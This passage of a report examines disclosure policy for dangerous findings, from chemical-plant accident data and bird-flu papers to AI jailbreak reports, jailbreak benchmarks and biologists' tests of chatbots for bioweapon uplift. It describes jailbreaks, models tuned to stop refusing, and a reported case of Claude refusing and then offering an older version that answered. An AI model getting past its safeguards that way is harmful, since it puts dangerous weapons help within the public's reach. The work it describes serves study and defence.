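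Campaigners had reason to think publication would work. After the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, Congress set up the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of the pollution from individual American factories. Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, reports that the listed releases fell by 46% in the inventory's first 11 years. Analysts call the mechanism "shock and shame", in which neighbours and journalists see the numbers and put pressure on the company, and managers are embarrassed into acting. The drop doesn't prove that publicity worked, particularly since firms could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. But EPA was impressed enough to want more programmes like it.

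Police and intelligence agencies objected to putting the accident scenarios online. The planned search tool would have let someone on the other side of the world look for plants by postcode or chemical and pick the one where an accident would hurt the most people, without leaving a record. In late 1998 the agencies and EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off the website. But under the Freedom of Information Act, EPA would still have had to give the complete plans to anyone who asked, and that person could then post them.

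The chairman of the House Commerce Committee, Tom Bliley, also pressed EPA to stop, and the release went on hold, as Route Fifty's *Don't succumb to a Net-driven secrecy panic* (1999) describes. In May 1999 the Clinton administration proposed distributing the scenarios on paper, Macavinta (1999) reported. Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) that August. The act:

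- blocked freedom-of-information requests for the scenarios for a year, and permanently if the government wrote access rules in time;
- told the president to weigh the terrorism risk of Internet posting against the incentive that publicity gives companies to prevent accidents;
- let anyone read paper copies for a limited number of plants anywhere in the country;
- fined officials who released the scenarios without permission, up to a total of $1 million a year for one person or organisation, with no prison term;
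- required most plants to hold a public meeting about their plans, or to post a summary if they were small businesses, and to certify to the FBI that they had done so.

The act also allowed "qualified researchers", who could come from campaign groups, to see the scenarios with the names of the plants, but they could not pass on any part of them. The law separately barred these researchers and government employees from publishing a national or state ranking of plants drawn from the data. A list of the most dangerous plants would have been the natural thing for a critic to publish, but also the most useful page for an attacker. If a cardiologist had received GSK's rosiglitazone trial results on these terms, he could have repeated every calculation in the 2007 paper but would have had to keep the answer to himself.

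Congress left some gaps in the restrictions. Once a company had published its own scenario, the restrictions on that scenario no longer applied. States could release accident data collected under their own laws, and the penalties did not apply to ordinary readers. The Justice Department and EPA issued the access rules in August 2000, and the government set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings. Angela Logomasini of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism* that the rules might well ensure the scenarios ended up online anyway.

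Access to the less sensitive parts of the plans has narrowed too. Beierle reports that EPA staff took information about the plans off the agency's website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the government did something similar. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous*, surveyed 186 homeland security officials, and 67% said the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, while only five people said it had decreased.

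EPA resumed online publication on 1 March 2024 with a public tool containing information about the plants. Industry associations asked the agency to shut the tool down, which it had done by late April 2025, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The agency then proposed changes to the tool and invited public comments until May 2026. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, objected that people could hardly comment on changes to a tool they could no longer see. As of July 2026 the tool was still offline, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, and the public had to go to a federal reading room to read the accident scenarios.

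It is very hard to say whether any of this prevented an attack. Beierle wrote in 2003 that the terrorism risk from disclosure was "not yet well-understood", and because the scenarios were kept offline, nobody could find out what would have happened if they had been posted. Nobody knows, either, how many plants would have switched to safer chemicals if their neighbours could have looked up the scenarios online. According to Beierle, most people by 2003, including those in industry, accepted that a plant's neighbours had a right to know about its dangers, but there was no such agreement about journalists and campaign groups in other places. Local meetings and reading rooms serve the neighbours fairly well, but they make it difficult for a critic to compare a thousand plants.

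### Poisoned milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford's business school, and his colleague Yifan Liu wrote a mathematical model of an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. They estimated that the attack could poison several hundred thousand people if nobody noticed in time, and that testing the milk would cost less than a cent a gallon. Wein wanted people to know that the government's security guidelines for the dairy industry were voluntary, and he thought they should be compulsory.

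The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) was about to publish the paper when Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked it not to. He called the paper a road map for terrorists. The journal postponed publication while the Academy's leaders met government officials to discuss the objection. Wein had already described the danger in an opinion article in the *New York Times*, so the general idea was already public.

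PNAS printed the paper that summer. Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, argued in an editorial that Wein and Liu had used information anyone could already find, so a terrorist would gain little from the paper. Other scientists could use it to improve the model and plan defences. Lewis and colleagues later recommended the same test. Warren had considered it too, but he gave more weight to the skill it takes to assemble public facts. Simonson's objection makes most sense on Warren's view, because a model that brings scattered figures together might save an attacker some work even if every figure is public.

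There is no known attack of the kind the paper described. Publishing the paper let other scientists check one of its assumptions. In 2010 Weingart and colleagues reported laboratory tests in which ordinary pasteurisation destroyed far more of the toxin than Wein and Liu had expected, which made the threat look considerably smaller. Withholding the botulinum sequence in 2013 delayed a similar correction.

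### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly between humans. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Some scientists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread this way among mammals. The teams wanted governments to take the possibility seriously and to watch wild viruses for similar changes.

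Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in September 2011. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this. Bruce Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, was willing to consider redaction this time if the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

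The US government never produced a workable system for sharing the withheld details with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, and in which countries. Laboratories near the outbreaks in Asia had a strong claim, but every extra recipient made a leak more likely. Export law was another obstacle, because research that anyone can read is generally exempt from export controls. Removing the details from the published paper could have removed that exemption, and scientists would then have needed a licence to send the details abroad. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he submitted his revised manuscript to *Science*.

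In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that redaction wasn't practical in the near term and favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to look at revised manuscripts. These made some reassuring facts clearer, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

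The board had also heard more about how the results could help people who track the virus, and the American government had just introduced a policy for overseeing such research at an earlier stage. So the reversal doesn't mean everyone agreed the original worry was foolish, and a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. No misuse of either paper is publicly known, but the benefit is disputed. Supporters pointed out that health agencies could now look for the same changes in wild viruses, while sceptics doubted that anyone was collecting enough samples for this to be much use.

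### Who could keep the details secret

The chemical-plant law kept its information scarce for longer than any of the other attempts, probably mainly because the government held the whole collection. One person could guess at the worst accident in a single town but could not easily reconstruct the plans for thousands of sites. In the hydrogen-bomb case, Morland had worked out the design from outside, so other outsiders could too, and a court order against one magazine did not stop Hansen. A jailbreak for a public chatbot is closer to Morland's article, since anyone with an account can look for it. An AI developer's private test results are more like the chemical plans, because the developer can decide who sees them.

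In the other two disputes, the objectors relied mostly on persuasion. PNAS considered the objection and published anyway. The flu journals were prepared to follow the board's advice, although it wasn't binding, and changed their plans after the board changed its advice.

Redaction failed for practical reasons in the flu case, but *The Progressive* never tried it. Government officials offered to rewrite the secret passages, and Knoll refused because he thought secrecy itself was the scandal. Only the chemical-plant law set up a working system, which defined who could read the full data and penalized releasing it. A journal editor with an accepted paper could not do the same, because it took Congress several months and a new statute. A later section covers examples of tiered access that worked without a special law. The flu dispute suggests that such arrangements have to exist before a dangerous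 finding arrives.

Publishing a weakness makes more sense if somebody can fix it. Dairies, for example, could test their milk, and a chemical plant could store less of a poison or replace it with something safer. Shapiro and Siegel argue that revealing a weakness can make people safer overall if its owner would otherwise leave it unfixed. They cite government reports on poor security at American nuclear power plants, which played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. They also describe a problem with telling only the government. Companies report weaknesses more willingly if the law protects them from being sued, but that protection gives them less reason to fix them.

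The hydrogen bomb had no equivalent repair, because nobody could change the physics. Morland thought governments should control nuclear materials because they could not control the information. Better surveillance and vaccines could reduce the danger from flu but not remove it.

None of these cases proves that publication caused an attack or that secrecy prevented one. This lack of proof is weak evidence for openness, because such attacks are rare and the people who plan them do not cite their sources. Even good records may not settle the matter. Warren had sworn statements about who could have seen the two bomb reports left on the library shelves at Los Alamos, but he wrote that whether foreign scientists or spies had obtained the secret could "only be a matter of conjecture".

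## How does software security disclose flaws, and does the method work for AI models?

The scientists who wrote about poisoned milk and bird flu negotiated with officials over one paper at a time, without an agreed procedure. People who look for flaws in software face the same problem regularly, and many follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it time to repair the flaw, and then publish. Some companies still use the older name, "responsible disclosure". Firms that test AI models have borrowed the routine, but it depends on the recipient of the report being able to repair the product, which is often not possible with AI.

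### From private report to publication

Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that might let an attacker read private files or take over a machine, first reports it to the vendor. The vendor is the company or volunteer project that makes the software. The report needs enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the problem. The AI-security firm Mindgard, for example, has a *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for flaws it finds in other companies' products. Under this policy, a report includes the likely impact, the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw, a minimal demonstration and suggested remedies. The vendor confirms the problem, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder then publishes an advisory, so that users know why they should install the patch and other engineers can avoid the same mistake.

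If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which is the best known. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor. They initially plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to make contact, so a vendor can't delay publication just by not replying.

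CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the same 45-day deadline for publishing every flaw reported to the centre, whether or not a patch exists by then. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing an established technical standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date. The rule has kept almost the same wording since CERT/CC (2000) announced it to a security mailing list in October of that year.

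Other organisations allow more time. Trail of Bits, an American security company, gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch. If a vendor does so in time, the company publishes the details 30 days after the patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes this "90+30" rule as similar to that of Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 120 days. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, another AI security company, gives 60.

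| Organisation | Time for a repair | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publication, with or without a patch |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days, sometimes 30 more | Public advisory |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days | If a patch arrives in time, details 30 days after it |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Limited advisory, if the vendor is silent or has no reasonable excuse |

Suppose a vendor learns of a flaw on 1 March and releases a patch on 30 April. CERT/CC would normally publish the flaw on 15 April, leaving users without a patch for about two weeks after the flaw became public. Trail of Bits would wait until 30 May, giving users a month to install the patch before attackers could read how the flaw works. The longer schedule also gives more time to any attacker who has found the flaw independently.

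### Why vendors take outsiders seriously

The finder of a flaw usually has no contract with the vendor and no legal authority over it. While the flaw stays secret, a vendor that puts off the repair loses little, because customers don't know to complain. Once a publication date is set, a vendor that delays too long risks those complaints. The Zero Day Initiative says it believes that when it publishes an advisory about an unrepaired flaw, the vendor will understand its responsibility to customers and "react appropriately". This is what the programme hopes will happen, and it doesn't show how much faster vendors actually work.

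The threat to publish works only if the vendor cannot veto publication. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, some of them with AI agents, is gentler. OpenAI reports flaws privately and, with some exceptions, publishes only after the vendor or maintainer explicitly agrees. This works for OpenAI because vendors respond to its reports. An unknown researcher following the same rule would depend on the vendor's goodwill.

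Someone who threatens to publish a flaw also doesn't have to threaten to publish every detail. The Zero Day Initiative's limited advisory is meant for defenders and includes ways for users to protect themselves. A critic of AI can't credibly threaten to publish a model's instructions for making a weapon, since doing so would endanger the public more than the company, but she can threaten to name the model and say what it did.

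Deadlines had critics from the beginning. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline, security expert Alan Paller told Government Technology that keeping quiet for so long helped attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also conceded that CERT/CC would face complaints whatever it did. Another commentator attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with "full disclosure", the practice of publishing flaws in full. Corey Cohen, who worked at CERT/CC, said the centre mainly wanted to publish a wider range of information.

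Paller's objection can be put as a calculation. Suppose attackers do *s* units of harm a day while a flaw is secret and *p* units a day once it is public, with *p* larger than *s*. The vendor takes *T* days to repair the flaw if nobody presses it, and *t* days if the flaw is public. Immediate publication does less harm overall if:

p × t < s × T, which is the same as p / s < T / t

If publication makes attacks ten times as harmful per day but cuts the repair time from 300 days to 20, a factor of 15, publication does less total harm. If the vendor still needs 60 days, the factor is only 5 and secrecy is better. Coordinated disclosure sets a publication date in the hope that the patch arrives first, which would give the faster repair without the extra attacks.

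The calculation is crude. Some users never install patches, and nobody has a good estimate of *s*, because attackers don't announce the secret flaws they know about. But it shows that when a flaw can't be repaired, publication can't shorten the period of exposure and raises the harm per day for as long as anybody uses the product. A critic who publishes must then have some other benefit in mind, such as helping people defend themselves by other means, or persuading a regulator to act before the next product comes out.

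### What counts as a repair

A software engineer can often find the faulty lines of code, rewrite them, and show that the old attack no longer works. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the few that make it vulnerable to a jailbreak, so developers usually work around the weakness.

Mindgard accepts workarounds as repairs, including filtering the model's inputs or outputs, tightening its standing instructions, and changing the system around it. Mindgard judges a repair by how well it holds up, so the case may stay open if a tester can get past it by rewording the request. Because retraining a model is slow and costly, Mindgard will consider giving a vendor extra time if the vendor protects users with temporary measures.

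These adjustments are sensible, but they make when the process ends a matter of opinion. A developer may honestly report that it has blocked a jailbreak, and the next morning a tester may find a variation that works. They could then disagree about whether it is the old flaw, whose deadline is about to expire, or a new one that deserves a fresh 90 days. The tester both published the rules and applies them, which gives her considerable power over a developer that has made a real effort.

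Publicity doesn't guarantee a lasting repair either. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, for the research organisation FAR.AI. A jailbreak already published for the model's predecessor worked on the new model unchanged, although the developer could have learned about the weakness and tested for it before the release.

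A critic also needs different evidence than a software researcher does. An AI model can refuse a request one minute and answer it the next, so a single alarming reply is weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. A useful report gives the developer the exact version tested, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. The critic can also publish most of that without helping an attacker much.

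### Mindgard's report on the Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights downloadable by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers. That month, Mindgard found it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm.

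Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, which relays a BBC report, reports that the jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations, then offered recommendations and further ideas. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that once the jailbreak worked, a model would talk about any subject.

Mindgard told Moonshot about the jailbreak on 27 July and published on 12 September, 47 days later, according to *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, an account of the same report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Mindgard named the company and the models but withheld the essential details of the jailbreak. It says Moonshot reacted only after the BBC asked the company for comment.

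Forty-seven days matches neither of the two deadlines in the policy that Mindgard had on its website in April 2026. One passage sets a 90-day deadline, which would have run until 25 October, and another has the firm publishing 30 days after its first report, which would have been 26 August. The policy also has a separate route for a vendor that stays silent after at least three attempts to reach it over 30 days or more, and Mindgard's account of Moonshot's silence fits that route best. Critics who want vendors to take a deadline seriously would do better to state only one.

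Mindgard also published less than it normally promises in its policy. The policy's list of what to publish includes guidance on reproducing the flaw and enough technical detail to demonstrate it. Publishing these details is reasonable for an ordinary software bug, but much less so for a jailbreak that works on every dangerous subject. The policy allows exceptions, and Mindgard seems to have made one.

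This left the public with a serious accusation against a named developer and little means of checking it. Neither newspaper's account includes a success rate or a comparison with other models. Mindgard also had not established whether the answers about weapons and assassinations would work in practice. Its evidence therefore concerns the safeguards, which should have stopped the conversation, and doesn't show that Kimi makes anyone more able to cause harm. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains from attention to any developer's failure to secure a model. That is a reason to want the missing numbers, though it isn't evidence that the finding was wrong.

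Moonshot replied that its models refuse such requests at a high rate. This could be true without contradicting Mindgard, because a model may refuse nearly every dangerous question asked plainly and still answer one disguised with a jailbreak. A refusal rate means little unless the developer also says what kind of request it measured.

The publicity had some effect. Moonshot said it had begun an internal review, was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and welcomed outside testing. If Mindgard's account is accurate, a journalist's question achieved more than seven weeks of private notice. But a review doesn't fix the flaws, and one case can't show that publicity generally works better than a private deadline.

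Mindgard reported a second problem that fits the software disclosure method better. It believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on computing resources connected to the model, reach the internet and launch cyberattacks from there. If those resources belong to a service that Moonshot runs, the company can restrict what the model may do there, much as it would patch any other online service. It can't do this for a copy running on somebody else's computer.

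### When copies are already out

Moonshot released the full weights of K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence gives the company some control over businesses that use its model commercially, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning an assassination.

Moonshot can't recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded. A software vendor has a similar problem with customers who ignore updates, but it can send them a patch and urge them to install it. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a patch and can keep the old copy.

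The K3 release schedule suggests a better time for the private report. People could first use the model on 16 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within 11 days. During that time the company could still have postponed the release and strengthened the model, but Mindgard's notice arrived on the last day. Even if Mindgard had written on the first morning, every deadline in the table would have expired after the weights were out. The Zero Day Initiative waits 15 business days just to conclude that a vendor isn't going to reply.

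For an open-weight model, the important deadline is the release of the weights. A critic who finds something serious before that date needs an answer from the developer within days. If none comes, the critic could warn the public that the developer is about to release a model with weak safeguards, without explaining how to get past them. Software researchers seldom face this situation, because the product they attack can still be repaired later. Testers who work with a developer before release have more time, but Mindgard wrote to Moonshot as an outsider.

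### One jailbreak and several companies

A report also has to reach everyone who can act on it. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures also worked when Mindgard tried it on Grok, which is made by the rival company SpaceXAI.

A single software flaw can affect many products, for example when it is in a component they share. The finder, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, can look up which products include the component and tell their makers at the same time. No such list exists for jailbreaks. Two models may share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways, and the only way to find out is to try the jailbreak on each model. People who run open-weight models on their own servers may also be affected, and the finder has no way to contact them.

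Choosing when to publish gets harder as more companies are involved. If the critic publishes as soon as the first company has a fix, she exposes the other companies' users. If she waits for the slowest, one careless company can keep the public uninformed about all of them. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, as in the flu dispute.

A partial answer is to publish the warning early and withhold the method for longer. Users then know that the weakness is common, and each developer can ask for the details. But the warning is itself an attention hazard, because skilled attackers may start looking for the shared jailbreak.

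### A dangerous ability is not a bug

Coordinated disclosure works best on mistakes that a vendor can remove completely, such as a faulty password check. It works less well when a model can explain a step towards a biological weapon. A developer can block the jailbreak that exposed this knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the model, and another jailbreak may expose it again.

The developer could try to train a new model without the knowledge. The new model might be less useful to legitimate biologists, and the older model would still be dangerous wherever people kept copies.

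The people who can reduce this risk may work outside AI development, including at health agencies, the police and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. Mint reports that experts who spoke to the BBC wanted better safeguards and more effort to identify and prosecute people who deliberately misuse AI. None of these groups is the "vendor" in a coordinated disclosure policy, and none can promise a fix within 90 days.

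According to Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI reports a flaw to the developer when it can be patched, and to the wider community when it can't. This reasoning is partly sound, since a company gains little from a private head start on a repair it can't make. But the wider community also includes attackers, and by the earlier calculation, extra detail only makes a flaw easier to use if nobody can shorten its life. The argument therefore supports warning people that a model's safeguards are weak, but not telling them how to defeat the safeguards.

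### Publishing scores and keeping the attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that builds standard tests for AI, has more detailed rules for flaws that nobody can centrally repair. It tested eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that publishing a benchmark differs from reporting a bug because a benchmark publicly compares products. People need to know how the testers reached the scores, but the prompts used to produce them are working jailbreaks.

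The testers wrote no new jailbreaks. They took twelve from published research, practitioners' reports and suggestions from the community, and left one out of the results because their automatic grader couldn't handle it. They started with 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven subjects such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Each model received the plain prompts first and then versions disguised with the jailbreaks. The difference is what Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap:

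resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack

Across all the models, the share of safe answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if each model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that some models may have failed to understand the disguised question, or refused because it looked like a jailbreak. The grader may also have made mistakes.

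MLCommons published an overall grade and a resilience gap for each model. It also published the scoring rules, the grader's measured error rates, and results for each subject and each broad type of attack, pooled across all eight models. It withheld the prompts, the code, the specific jailbreaks and the grader's settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can ask to see the full record under controlled conditions. So far one member organisation has reviewed how the testers carried out the attacks.

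The prompts are also kept secret because a developer could otherwise train its model to refuse exactly those prompts, raising its score without making the model any safer. Repairing exactly the reported bug is the goal in ordinary software, but doing the equivalent on a jailbreak benchmark is cheating. Some academic benchmarks instead publish their attacks so that others can reproduce the work. One of them, JailbreakBench, makes openness a condition of submission.

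Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For each subject, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be undone, whether the information had a lawful use, and how skilled the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. This reasoning is close to what Lewis and colleagues applied to biology, and it led MLCommons to be especially careful with indiscriminate weapons, because attackers often lack the specialist knowledge needed for them.

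MLCommons reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, although such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that scores for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse, and it expects to publish them. How much to publish therefore depends on who would use the result and for what, as well as on severity.

For now MLCommons withholds each model's score on each subject, partly because it has accepted a member's condition that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and it can't yet calculate good ones. As a rough example, if a model gave unsafe answers to 3 of the 24 plain prompts on a subject, its measured rate would be 12.5%, but the ordinary 95% interval would run from about 4% to 31%. Two models could easily swap places in a ranking by chance. Reusing the same 24 prompts with more jailbreaks adds less information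 than writing new ones would. The grader also tends to label safe answers as unsafe, and the interval doesn't account for that error.

Developers get advance notice under MLCommons' rules but have little power to stop publication. The maker of an open-weight model can decline only if its licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking, and none of the eight did. There is no deadline for a repair, since copies already in circulation will stay as they are. Any pressure on developers must come from the grades, which customers can compare. There is no grade to compare on weapons, and Maple and colleagues expect to keep it that way in later versions. Readers can see that the models' safeguards against helping with weapons got worse under attack as a group, but not which model's safeguards failed.

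## What have critics held back about AI and biological weapons?

MLCommons had a set of written criteria for which weapons results to withhold, but most biologists who test chatbots for biological weapons risks have decided alone, or with a reporter, what to make public. Since 2023 they have carried test tubes into a government meeting, published an experiment and given transcripts to a newspaper. They usually kept the most alarming material private, which let AI companies reply that what had been released didn't prove much.

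### A box of test tubes

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box into a building next to the White House, according to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

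Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who drew lessons from the horsepox affair, helped prepare the demonstration. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It gave him accurate instructions and identified the raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting. The *Times* doesn't name the colleague, but the description fits Casagrande.

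The officials could see the evidence without anyone publishing it, and Bloomberg reports that it alarmed them. Bloomberg Law published its account sixteen months later, and in 2026 the *Times* still didn't name the virus.

The box was weaker evidence of uplift than it looked, because Esvelt knew what to ask and could tell that the answer was right. A beginner might have asked a worse question or trusted a wrong answer. The tubes showed that somebody with Esvelt's training could obtain the ingredients, which is a good argument for checking DNA orders more strictly. They didn't show that a person who needed the chatbot's help could have obtained them, or that anybody could have assembled them.

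Casagrande was also working on more systematic evidence. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he told a Senate forum that his company had worked with the developers of leading models since February of that year, including on controlled experiments. Several critics in this field, including Casagrande, were paid to test the products they were worried about.

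### The hackathon and its missing comparison group

In October 2023 Esvelt and colleagues published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), which describes a hackathon they ran. They told participants to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The participants typed openly malicious questions into two copies of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One copy was the ordinary version, and the researchers had tuned the other, which they called "Spicy", to stop refusing.

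The ordinary version usually rejected participants' questions, but the Spicy version gave some of them nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release.

The experiment is decent evidence that people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But the participants who used Spicy might have found the same information with a search engine, and the hackathon had no group that used one instead. An online essay, *Propaganda or Science*, raised this kind of objection to the evidence for banning powerful open-weight models. It examined every citation on biological risk in one policy paper and argued that most of them rested on a single "experiment" without a control group.

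One of the hackathon study's authors replied to the essay online and made substantial concessions. The team had considered including a group limited to Web searches but decided against it. The author agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the results didn't show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author still defended the warning about future models, arguing that a chatbot would mainly help an attacker as a cheap expert tutor who can explain why an experiment went wrong, so it matters little that the underlying facts are in textbooks.

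The researchers left out a comparison group, though the danger of the subject didn't require it. A result such as "five of twelve people found the same information with a search engine" would not help an attacker. The researchers did withhold most of the details of how to obtain the virus, which, as the author pointed out, kept a later comparison possible. If they had published the route, a new group of searchers could have found it in the paper.

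The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes another early exercise, in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour and explained how to create them. People held it up as proof that AI could help a malicious person with no scientific background, and many press reports followed an article about it in *Science*. The reports created an attention hazard before anybody had measured how much the chatbots helped.

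### What the New York Times printed

By 2026 the models were far better. On 29 April of that year the *New York Times* published an investigation by Gabriel Dance. Experts, some of them hired by AI companies to look for catastrophic risks, had given him and his colleagues more than a dozen chatbot conversations.

Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt shared a ChatGPT conversation about spreading biological material over an American city, a conversation with Google's Gemini about livestock diseases, and one in which Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt held back other chats because he thought them too dangerous to share.

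David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who has advised the federal government on biological threats, withheld more. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it in a public transit system to kill as many people as possible. He asked the *Times* not to print the name of the pathogen or some other details, in case they inspired an attack. He also wouldn't name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

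Leaving out the pathogen protects the public and withholds nothing most readers could use, whereas keeping the company anonymous mainly protects the company. The attention hazard in naming it was small, because the company had already changed the product by the time the article appeared. Relman said the new safeguards were insufficient, but outsiders don't know which product he meant, so other testers cannot check his claim and no company had to answer him.

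A third scientist, from the Midwest, kept his name out of the article because he feared professional reprisal. He had asked Google's Deep Research for instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and it returned 8,000 words. He said the instructions were not entirely accurate but could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

To make up for what its readers couldn't see, the *Times* showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work in one of America's most secure laboratories, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than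 to make it.

The reporters also tried the products themselves. After a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from the White House demonstration. Esvelt had said Anthropic adjusted Claude to refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about it, Claude refused but offered to continue with an older version, which then answered in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company designed Claude to offer the older version because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. These tests are stronger evidence than an expert's transcript, because people with no laboratory training got the answers from products anybody could use.

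Even the careful *Times* article spread the idea of the attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary published the same day, repeated the outline of Relman's story. The scientists who talked to the *Times* worried about giving attackers a road map, but they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make safer products.

### The companies' answer

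Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the *Times* that the chats were not detailed enough to let somebody cause harm. Google said that its biologists had reviewed the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, and found only publicly available and harmless information. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one from the Midwestern scientist. Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin, which was meant for rodents, to people. Sanderford disagreed, saying there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act.

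The companies were responding only to the chats they had been asked about, which did not include the ones Esvelt considered worst. A reader who accepts their answer has therefore learned only about his milder material. But Esvelt can't use the withheld chats to reply. If he releases them, he may cause the harm he is warning about. If he says that he has seen worse, readers have to take his word against that of three companies with their own biologists. He can also argue about the printed examples, but the companies may have the better case there.

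Nissen could send doubters to GSK's trial summaries, but a critic who has withheld the important transcript has no comparable source to show them. The seven reviewers only partly make up for this, because they could assess only the chats that the scientists were willing to share.

The printed examples may also overstate the danger, because they come from specialists who have spent a long time trying to get alarming answers. Esvelt has tested leading chatbots for years, sometimes under an invented identity. The *Times* doesn't report how many conversations ended in refusal or nonsense for each one that frightened somebody. Those numbers would make Esvelt's case easier to judge.

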